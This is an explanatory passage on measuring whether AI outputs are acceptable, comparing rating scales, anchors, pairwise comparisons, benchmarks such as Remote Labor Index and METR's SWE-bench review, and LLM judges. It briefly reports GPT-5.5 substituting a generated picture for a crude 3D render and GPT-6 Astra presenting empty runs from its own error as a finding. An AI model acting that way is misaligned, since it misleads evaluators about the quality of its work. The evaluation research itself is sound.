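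The hidden reference should score close to 100, so it fixes the top of the scale and helps identify unreliable listeners. Under the standard, engineers should exclude anyone who scores it below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings. The muffled copy belongs near the bottom, which gives listeners less reason to put the worst of several good systems there, as happened with synthetic voices. Even so, Sławomir Zieliński and colleagues found in 2007 that the choice of versions in a MUSHRA test could shift scores by up to 20%.

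A developer could hide known answers among AI outputs in the same way, and would soon find the raters who accept a dangerous dose, such as 10 grams of paracetamol. But audio engineers have an advantage, because the original recording has no compression flaws by definition. Even the original doesn't show how much loss is acceptable, since a muffled voice may be fine for a phone call but useless on a concert recording.

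When no sample is available, a label can serve as the anchor. Taste researchers often ask people to mark a line that runs from "no sensation" to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". The words "weak", "moderate" and "strong" appear at about 6%, 17% and 35% of its length, based on people's magnitude estimates.

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk promoted this top label as a way to compare how intensely different people taste things. Suppose every taste is twice as strong for Ann as for Ben. If the top of the line is the strongest taste they know, both may mark a bitter drink at 50, and the difference between them disappears. If the top is something like the glare of the sun, which is equally intense for both, Ann may mark 40 and Ben 20. The method assumes that the extreme a person imagines is unrelated to how strongly that person tastes. If Ann also imagines stronger extremes than Ben,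 the line will understate the difference.

"The best answer imaginable" would be a poor anchor for AI outputs. What raters can imagine depends on their expertise and on the systems they have used, so the top of the scale would rise as the technology improves.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can correct for differences in how people use a scale. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues described a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents gave themselves higher ratings on average, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for seven decades. Respondents also rated how much say fictional people had, based on short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. When the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

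The simplest version of the correction replaces each rating with its position among the same person's ratings of the vignettes, and it needs no statistical model. With two vignettes there are five possible positions: below the lower one, level with it, between the two, level with the higher one, and above it. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions.

Suppose two doctors use a seven-point scale to rate a new chatbot answer and two reference answers:

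| | Lenient doctor | Strict doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer that omits a serious warning | 4 | 2 |
| Reference answer that omits a trivial warning | 6 | 4 |
| New answer | 5 | 3 |

With a cut-off of 4, the new answer would pass on the lenient doctor's score and fail on the strict doctor's. After the correction, both doctors' scores put it at the same point between the two references.

The correction also deals with some context effects. A batch of excellent answers may lower a doctor's rating of the new answer, but it should also lower the ratings of reference answers rated in the same batch. However, the correction removes the doctor's own threshold along with the leniency, so someone still has to decide which reference answers are acceptable. If the hospital accepts a trivial omission but not a serious one, the new answer remains undecided until the hospital adds a reference closer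 to the line.

King and colleagues assumed that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the real question (response consistency), and that everyone perceives each vignette as being at the same level, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). Tests have had mixed results. In 2011 Arthur van Soest and colleagues found support for response consistency in students' reports of their drinking. The same year, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people's reports of their memory and mobility in England, and rejected both. A weaker test in their study didn't reject response consistency for memory and other mental abilities.

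Response consistency is more plausible for AI outputs than for these surveys, because the surveys ask people to judge themselves in one question and strangers in the other. Vignette equivalence is more doubtful. A rater who misses a wrong dose in a reference answer will place that answer too high, and new answers will then look worse by comparison. Developers need raters who can recognise any specialised errors in the reference answers.

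### How exam boards carry a pass mark forward

An exam board has to keep a pass equally demanding from year to year, even if one year's paper is harder than the last. Some boards and researchers do this with paired comparisons. De Maeyer, Van Daal and colleagues (2023) edited a collection of studies of this approach, *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work*.

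In one version, called simplified pairs, a judge compares a script (a student's completed exam) from this year with one from last year and picks the better. The scripts already have marks, and an analyst fits a curve that relates the choices to the difference in marks:

log-odds that this year's script wins = a + b · (this year's mark − last year's mark)

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. When two scripts have equal marks, the log-odds are 0.3, so judges prefer this year's script 57% of the time. Marks were therefore harder to earn this year. Two scripts are equally good when the log-odds are zero, which happens when this year's script is 3 marks lower (0.3/0.1). If last year's pass mark was 40, this year's should be 37.

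Tom Benton's simulations in the collection favour simplified pairs over current methods. But Lucy Chambers and Euan Cunningham found that judges' comparisons were influenced by things that should not count, such as handwriting and unanswered questions. A preference for neat handwriting does little harm if neat handwriting is equally common in both years, but it could move the pass mark if students began to type.

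Errors also accumulate when a board compares each year only with the one before. If each comparison has a random error of 1 mark, the typical error after ten years is √10, or about 3.2 marks. The board could return to the original scripts each time, but these become harder to compare with new ones as the syllabus changes.

In a variant that would suit AI developers, San Verhavert and colleagues placed new pieces of student work on a scale by comparing them with a reference set whose positions were already known. This did not make the scores less reliable. A developer could build such a set from answers that experts consider barely acceptable. Raters' choices between a new answer and a borderline one would then show how far the new answer is above or below the line.

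Comparing an answer with a borderline acceptable one is simplest when both respond to the same prompt. Writing a borderline answer for every prompt is feasible for a test with a few hundred prompts but not for a chatbot that receives millions. The alternative is to compare answers across prompts, but raters may then judge each answer relative to others of its kind.

Comparisons can transfer an existing pass mark, but people have to set the first one by deciding what quality of work deserves to pass.

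### When does a taint become unacceptable?

Food scientists have tried to find such a line by making a product gradually worse. In 2005 John Prescott and colleagues studied cork taint, a musty flavour that the chemical TCA gives to wine. They gave ordinary wine drinkers pairs of glasses, one with clean white wine and one with the same wine plus TCA, and asked which they preferred. The amount of TCA increased from pair to pair. The researchers defined the consumer rejection threshold as the concentration at which a statistically significant majority preferred the clean wine.

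People could detect the taint at 2.1 parts per trillion but did not reliably prefer the clean wine until it reached 3.1. The second threshold is more useful to a winemaker, because removing a flavour that nobody minds would waste money.

However, the definition of rejection depends on the number of tasters. With 60 people, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires at least 39 (65%) to prefer the clean wine. With 600 people, about 54% is enough. A larger study will therefore tend to find a lower rejection threshold even if tastes are identical. Fixing the required share in advance, at 75% for example, would remove this dependence, but someone would have to choose the share.

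The word "rejection" is also too strong, because a person who prefers the clean wine might still happily drink the other one. In 2015 Lima Filho and colleagues proposed two thresholds to separate liking a product less from disliking it. The first is where people begin to like the product less than the control. The second is where their average rating falls from liking to disliking, which on a nine-point scale is the neutral middle category.

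A developer could apply the same design to AI outputs by starting with a sound answer, either adding padding or removing useful details step by step, and asking raters at each step whether they would still use it. If everything else stays constant, the result shows how much of that one flaw people tolerate. It would not give a single line for all flaws, because an answer with a little padding and a little vagueness may be unacceptable even if either flaw alone would be tolerable.

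### A professional's work as the standard

Paid work often has a natural reference, because a professional has already done the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses such references to test AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

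Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts: it is worse, to the point that "a reasonable client" would not accept it; it is as good and acceptable; or it is better. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

Because each project has its own human reference, the method sets a separate zero point for each prompt, which ordinary preference data can't do. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The imagined client is meant to keep evaluators' personal tastes out of the verdict.

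The verdicts combine two standards: whether the work is as good as the freelancer's and whether it would satisfy the client. An agent's logo might be slightly worse than a freelancer's excellent one and still satisfy the client, but the scale has no category for "worse but acceptable". The freelancers also supplied the projects from their past work, so how high the standard is depends on which samples they chose to sell.

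The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate would be a better test of the line's reliability if a larger share of the work were close to it.

The benchmark also compares agents with each other and gives them Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry scores in other units (a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1). Mazeika and colleagues fixed the human professionals at 1,000, which gives the scale a meaningful reference point. Manus, the best agent at the launch in October 2025, scored 509. By the usual formula, a system 491 points behind should win 5.6% of the time, but Manus matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects. The discrepancy may come partly from the shape of the assumed noise, which matters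 most in lopsided contests. When almost all comparisons are far from the acceptability threshold, it's safer to count acceptances than to calculate them from scores.

Because the professionals' work stays the same, the automation rate can show absolute progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Part of the increase comes from how the agents were run. For the 15.8% result, agents had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

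### An automated judge that kept the order but lost the line

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge for these projects, an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted a single threshold so that the judge accepted about as much work from four earlier models as people had. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

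| Work judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it accepted far too much. Even if it had accepted every piece of work by Opus 4.8 that people accepted, more than half of its acceptances for that model would have been false.

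In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file, which AI judges often can't do reliably. Newer AI models probably produce more work with hidden faults like this, so a threshold that suited older models' obvious failures no longer works. Developers who base a threshold on human verdicts therefore have to recheck it with people whenever the system producing the outputs changes.

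### Meeting most of a standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared models with the standard it expects of its own employees. In the first round, models did tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and people graded the results against lists of requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

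Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure rather than a bare pass, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. One mistake like this can make an output unusable even if it meets most of the requirements.

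Averaging scores across requirements lets good points make up for a fatal flaw. A stricter rule is to accept work only if it meets every essential requirement. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how the freelance marketplace Upwork tested work this way. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each of 322 jobs that clients had already paid for, and labelled some criteria critical or important. Work counted as complete only if it met all of these.

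Under such a rule, a system's acceptance rate falls quickly as it becomes less reliable on each requirement. Suppose a job has ten essential requirements, and a system has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It completes about 60% of jobs. If the chance is 65%, it completes about 1%. Real failures tend to occur together, which makes the drop less steep, but a developer still can't infer an acceptance rate from an average score.

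Written criteria make the line explicit, so two people can argue about a particular item. They work best when their writers can foresee what might go wrong. Upwork used only jobs with a clearly defined scope, whereas Mazeika and colleagues gave up their lists of criteria partly because design quality is hard to specify in advance.

In Epoch's second round, published in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't show whether an employer could use a model's work, or even which of two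 tied models would do that work better.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Their work was therefore good enough by one standard but not by another, even though there was no disagreement about its quality.

### Code that passes its tests

In open-source software, a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, decide whether to merge a change, or add it to the official version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, instead runs tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Tests seem to provide an objective standard, since a program either passes or fails them.

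METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing tests with satisfying a reviewer. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to either accept or request changes to 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them who or what had written each one. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the acceptance rates are out of date for current systems, but the gap between passing tests and satisfying a reviewer still matters.

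Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Sometimes the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. In other cases it worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those can be sound reasons to reject working code, because the maintainers will have to read and repair it for years. In an earlier study with one model and 18 larger tasks, METR's own staff found that none of the passing solutions they reviewed was ready to merge.

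METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Perhaps standards had risen since the original decisions, or these reviewers were stricter than the colleagues who had made them. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to treat a single expert's verdict as the true line of acceptability.

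The maintainers' other answers suggest that many of these human solutions were close to the line of acceptability. On average, the maintainers rated them 90% of the way to being ready to merge. Small differences in strictness can change the verdict on such solutions, but they hardly affect the verdict on a solution that doesn't work at all.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets 50%, meaning maintainers accept its work half as often as human work they had previously merged. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. The correction is rough, since 68% comes from only 47 solutions. The true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model's adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. The comparison also favours the human solutions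 in one respect, because people had usually revised them after feedback, while the models had one attempt.

### Who chooses the standard, and what happens when it moves

These methods leave the choice of standard to different people. A maintainer cares how much work the code takes to maintain, which a user of the program never sees. A freelancer's client may accept a drawing that an engineer would reject as unsafe. Doctors know which advice from a hospital's chatbot is dangerous, but patients are better judges of whether they can understand it. The hospital could require doctors to approve the advice for safety and patients to approve it for clarity, instead of averaging their verdicts.

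Any of these standards can change over time. METR warns that maintainers may judge code differently as AI agents write and review more of it. They might become stricter because they receive more code than they can check, or more lenient because mistakes have become easier to fix. Clients may also expect more once good illustrations cost almost nothing. An agent that matches a freelancer's work from several years ago would then score well on the Remote Labor Index but disappoint a client today.

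The set of tasks can change even when the standard doesn't. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is reasonable in a test of what models still can't do, but it affects the scores. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on eleven others, dropping the first task lowers its average from 68% to 65%, even though its work hasn't changed.

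A developer can detect a moving standard by keeping a fixed set of outputs and asking people to judge it again from time to time. Suppose raters accept 80% of the set in January and 68% in December. The log-odds of acceptance have fallen from 1.39 to 0.75, so the line has risen by about 0.63. If it has risen equally for all outputs, a new output that half the raters accept in December would have been accepted by about 65% of them in January. The set should contain many borderline outputs, because raters will go on accepting excellent answers and rejecting terrible ones even if the line moves a lot. It should also be large enough that raters don't remember their earlier verdicts.

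The correction is right for measuring progress, but it can be wrong for deciding what to send to a patient. If a medical authority lowers the safe dose of a drug, doctors should start rejecting answers they accepted in January, and restoring the old line would bring back the outdated advice. So when the verdicts on the fixed set change, the hospital has to find out why before it adjusts anything. It can show the doctors the old borderline examples again if they have merely grown used to better answers, but it has to replace the examples if medical knowledge has changed.

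## Do ratings and comparisons of AI outputs agree, and which is more reliable?

When people both rate and compare the same AI outputs, the answer with the higher rating often doesn't win the comparison. Part of the disagreement is noise, but people also notice different things when they see one answer alone than when they see two side by side.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In one task, people rated single answers from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers and either picked the better one or called them equal. The team then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 counted as preferred to an answer rated 4. These are the results for 500 pairs:

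| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both treated the answers as equal | 13.3% |
| Equal ratings, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| Ratings and comparison favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Unrelated judgments with the same numbers of wins and ties would have agreed on about 33%.

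However, most of the mismatches involve a tie in one of the methods, and people also disagree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". With the same half credit, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that switching methods causes about as much disagreement as switching people.

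The pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed were also closer in quality than the others, so small influences could change the result. In one example, people comparing two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also describe the opposite pattern, in which raters rewarded density and people making comparisons cared more about accuracy.

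The choice of method also affected which training data seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca-7B's win rate, in percentage points:

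| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

A developer would conclude that comparisons are much better training data if they tested the models by comparison, but would see hardly any difference if they tested them with ratings.

### Reward models trained on matched data

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons usually learn from different prompts and answers, so it is hard to tell which format is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both formats for the same prompts and answers. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

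Here the two kinds of judgment agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the stated preference. One likely reason is that the same people gave both judgments with both answers in front of them, so even their ratings were partly comparisons. The team also combined the judgments of several annotators, which reduces noise. Comparisons still added some detail. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

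The team trained the rating-based model to predict the helpfulness score directly. It trained the comparison-based models with the Bradley-Terry loss, and in one version it multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"). All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The team tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

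| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons did about equally well once training used the strength of each preference. A model trained on both did best, and further adjusting that model's weights raised its score to 94.1, ahead of more than 140 other reward models in October 2024.

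Like most tests of reward models, RewardBench checks only whether a model ranks answers correctly. The rating-based model is better suited to recognising an acceptable answer, because its scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating labels, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The best combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the rating-based model for filtering training data by an absolute cut-off.

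### Features that are hard to judge alone

Noise makes ratings and comparisons disagree at random, but they can also disagree systematically. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new tended to offer more.

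Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore has little effect on someone who sees one dictionary alone, but 10,000 looks like too few next to a dictionary with twice as many.

In another experiment, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

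| | More experience, lower grades | Less experience, higher grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students confirmed that they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of how much experience 70 programs represented.

Separate ratings and direct comparisons can put the same options in opposite orders, even when both ask about acceptability. By contrast, a context effect that lowers every rating in a strong batch can leave the order of the outputs unchanged. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Max Bazerman and others on settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the second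 the higher rating. People can easily see that a single offer is unequal, but they can see the extra $100 only by comparing the two offers.

The same could happen with a chatbot's answers about a drug. Suppose one answer lists four side effects in tidy prose, and another lists nine but has clumsy formatting. A rater who isn't a pharmacist and sees the answers separately may not know that four is too few, and will rate the tidy answer higher. If the rater sees both answers together, it is obvious that the tidy one leaves out side effects.

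Comparison isn't always more reliable, though. *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* points out that people who see options together can give too much weight to features that hardly affect their experience. Chatbot users usually see one answer, so a slight difference in tone that decides a comparison may not matter to them, whereas a missing warning matters even if they never notice its absence.

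Separate ratings and side-by-side comparisons can also put the same items in opposite orders. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets favoured the larger one. The comparison seems right for dinnerware, because the owner can throw the broken pieces away. But if a long AI answer contains a wrong dose, a patient can't safely use the rest of it, because they may not know which part is wrong.

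Raters can judge a feature on its own more easily if they know what counts as good. Hsee and colleagues argue that when people know the neutral point, they see values above it as good and values below it as bad. A hospital could therefore give its raters a list of side effects every answer must mention, so that they could reject a tidy but incomplete answer without seeing a better one.

### Why translation researchers kept changing methods

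Machine translation evaluation has moved from ratings to comparisons and back. In the first contest of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), in 2006, judges used five-point scales for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning a translation keeps). *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) explains that categories such as "most meaning" and "much meaning" were hard to tell apart. Judges also agreed poorly with each other. From 2008 to 2016, the official results came from rankings, according to *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018).

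*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that judges agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgments when they ranked translations than when they rated them. Rankings also suited the contest because, as *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) points out, the organisers wanted to order the systems and did not need an absolute measure of quality.

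But rankings don't show how much better one translation is than another, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 190 for twenty. In 2016, WMT tried direct assessment, in which a judge sees one translation at a time and rates it on a slider from 0 to 100. The results correlated so well with the rankings that direct assessment became the official method for adequacy in 2017.

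That test showed that direct assessment could replace rankings in a contest, but not that a score of 70 meant the same thing to different judges or in different years. Microsoft has also used direct assessment to decide whether to release translation systems, and that decision depends on the systems' absolute scores as well as their ranking.

As machine translation improved, researchers began to doubt that ordinary raters could judge it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators read whole documents and mark individual errors using the MQM framework. Crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' error marks, which clearly separated human translations from machine translations despite earlier claims that machines had matched human quality.

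Marking and classifying every error, as MQM does, requires trained experts and is expensive. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, in which annotators mark each error and its severity, but not its type, and then give the translation an overall score. This was 32% faster than MQM, and the annotators agreed more with each other. Their overall scores were also better than scores calculated from the marked errors alone. Professional translators used the method for WMT's 2024 contest, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

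Comparisons have since returned in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), which tests marking errors in two translations side by side and a simpler side-by-side ranking that costs about a third less than MQM.

Error marking addresses the problem Hsee described, because annotators look for faults before they give a score. A mistranslated word is also an error regardless of what other systems produced.

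### When comparisons are less noisy

It might seem that ratings must contain at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can turn two ratings into an order. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. Half of the tasks' versions asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the other half asked which of two numbers was larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Four of the tasks had these results:

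| Task | Mistakes when comparing | Mistakes when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 seconds | 305 seconds |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 seconds | 525 seconds |

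In all the tasks, people made fewer mistakes when comparing than when rating. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by giving each a number and checking which number is larger.

Comparisons can contain fewer mistakes than scores and still give worse estimates, because a comparison records only which item seemed better, not by how much. Suppose two items have nearly the same quality, and judgments of the difference between them vary along a normal curve. Recording only the winner keeps about 64% of the information in the size of the perceived difference. If the items are two standard deviations apart, it keeps only about 13%, because nearly every comparison has the same result. Comparisons therefore need to be less noisy than scores to make up for the loss, especially when the items differ widely.

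Shah and colleagues derived limits on the error of the best possible estimates. With either method, the average squared error for each item is proportional to

d · σ² / n

where d is the number of items, n is the number of judgments and σ is the noise in one judgment. For comparisons, there is an additional factor that grows with the spread of the items. Adding items or judgments changes both errors in the same proportion, so *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) concludes that the choice between the methods depends on their noise and on the spread of the items. A developer can measure the noise by trying both methods on a few outputs of known quality.

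This theory does not address comparisons' lack of an absolute zero point. Shah and colleagues set the average quality of the items to zero and measured errors relative to that average, so comparisons can be more accurate than ratings by this measure without showing which items are acceptable.

### Scores from judges with unknown scales

Ratings are hard to compare across judges when each judge uses a different scale. Conference organisers sometimes try to correct for this by adjusting each reviewer's scores, but John Langford, the programme chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, found such corrections "significantly harmful". Many researchers have concluded that only the order of each reviewer's scores is useful.

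*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that scores can be more informative than the rankings they imply, even when each reviewer uses a different, unknown scale. In the simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. A reviewer may use any scale, as long as they would give a better paper a higher score. Neither reviewer has ranked the papers, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better.

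Suppose two papers are assigned at random, one each, to a lenient reviewer and a strict one. The lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the other 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Picking the paper with the higher score is right only if the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, so it does no better than guessing. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of reviewer scales.

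A rule that includes some chance can. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and gap is the difference between the two scores. The larger the gap, the more the rule relies on the scores.

| Who gets the better paper | Score of the better paper | Score of the other paper | Chance of picking the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 72% |
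| Strict reviewer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 36% |

The average is 54%, which is better than guessing. The rule works because, whenever the higher score can point to either paper, the gap between the scores is larger when it points to the better paper. The difference in quality then adds to the difference in leniency, whereas it partly cancels that difference when the higher score points to the worse paper.

The result is important in principle, but the advantage may be tiny in practice. It also assumes that a reviewer's scores always match the order in which that reviewer would rank the papers. Wang and Shah warn that this may not hold for quick crowdsourced tasks, and the data from Bansal and colleagues suggest they are right. The proof also doesn't help decide which papers to accept, because if a reviewer can use any scale, a score of 0.7 could go to an excellent paper or a terrible one.

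### When a language model is the judge

Language models now do much of this judging, and they too give different results when they score answers one at a time than when they compare them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgments than absolute scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that comparisons agree better with people, but that they are more vulnerable to superficial features such as length and tone. Single scores, however, are easier to manipulate with answers written to fool the judge.

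*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) measured how superficial features affect AI judges' scores and direct comparisons. Another model rewrote answers that a judge had ranked lower, making them sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by their scores. In a separate test, the judges saw pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. They gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

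These results favour single scores, but a judge can also be stable because it fails to distinguish between answers. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference and would always rate equal answers equally. The four judges in the experiment were also fairly old models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that a preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

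Some disagreement comes from coarse scales. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own comparisons in 23.3% of cases, including those where it scored two answers equally but clearly preferred one. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, reduced the conflicts to 14.9%. Suppose the model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both would normally get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

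Sometimes the comparison, rather than the score, is misleading. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The models usually picked a winner, even though their average scores for the two answers in a pair typically differed by less than half a point out of 10. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. One model also tended to prefer whichever answer came first.

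Such reversals matter less if the answers are almost equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that tests of AI judges should account for the gap in quality between answers, because pairs with a wide gap tend to matter more. Position can still affect scores when answers are judged one at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges and found that the order in which the instructions listed the possible scores affected which score the judges chose.

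### Agreeing on the order but not on what to accept

Like the lenient and strict doctors described earlier, two raters can have the same preferences but different standards. If they rank ten answers in the same order, but one accepts the best eight and the other only the best three, they make the same accept-or-reject decision on only five of them. Conversely, if all ten answers are clearly good enough, two raters can accept every one and still disagree about which is best.

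Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found such a gap between AI and human reviewers. They had GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The model either scored each paper from 1 to 10 or compared papers in pairs, and they converted the comparisons into Elo scores. They counted a score of 6 or more as acceptance.

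| | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Share of papers scored below 6 by people that the AI also rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |

Ratings and comparisons ordered the papers about equally well, but 97% of the individual ratings were between 6 and 8, so the AI accepted almost every paper.

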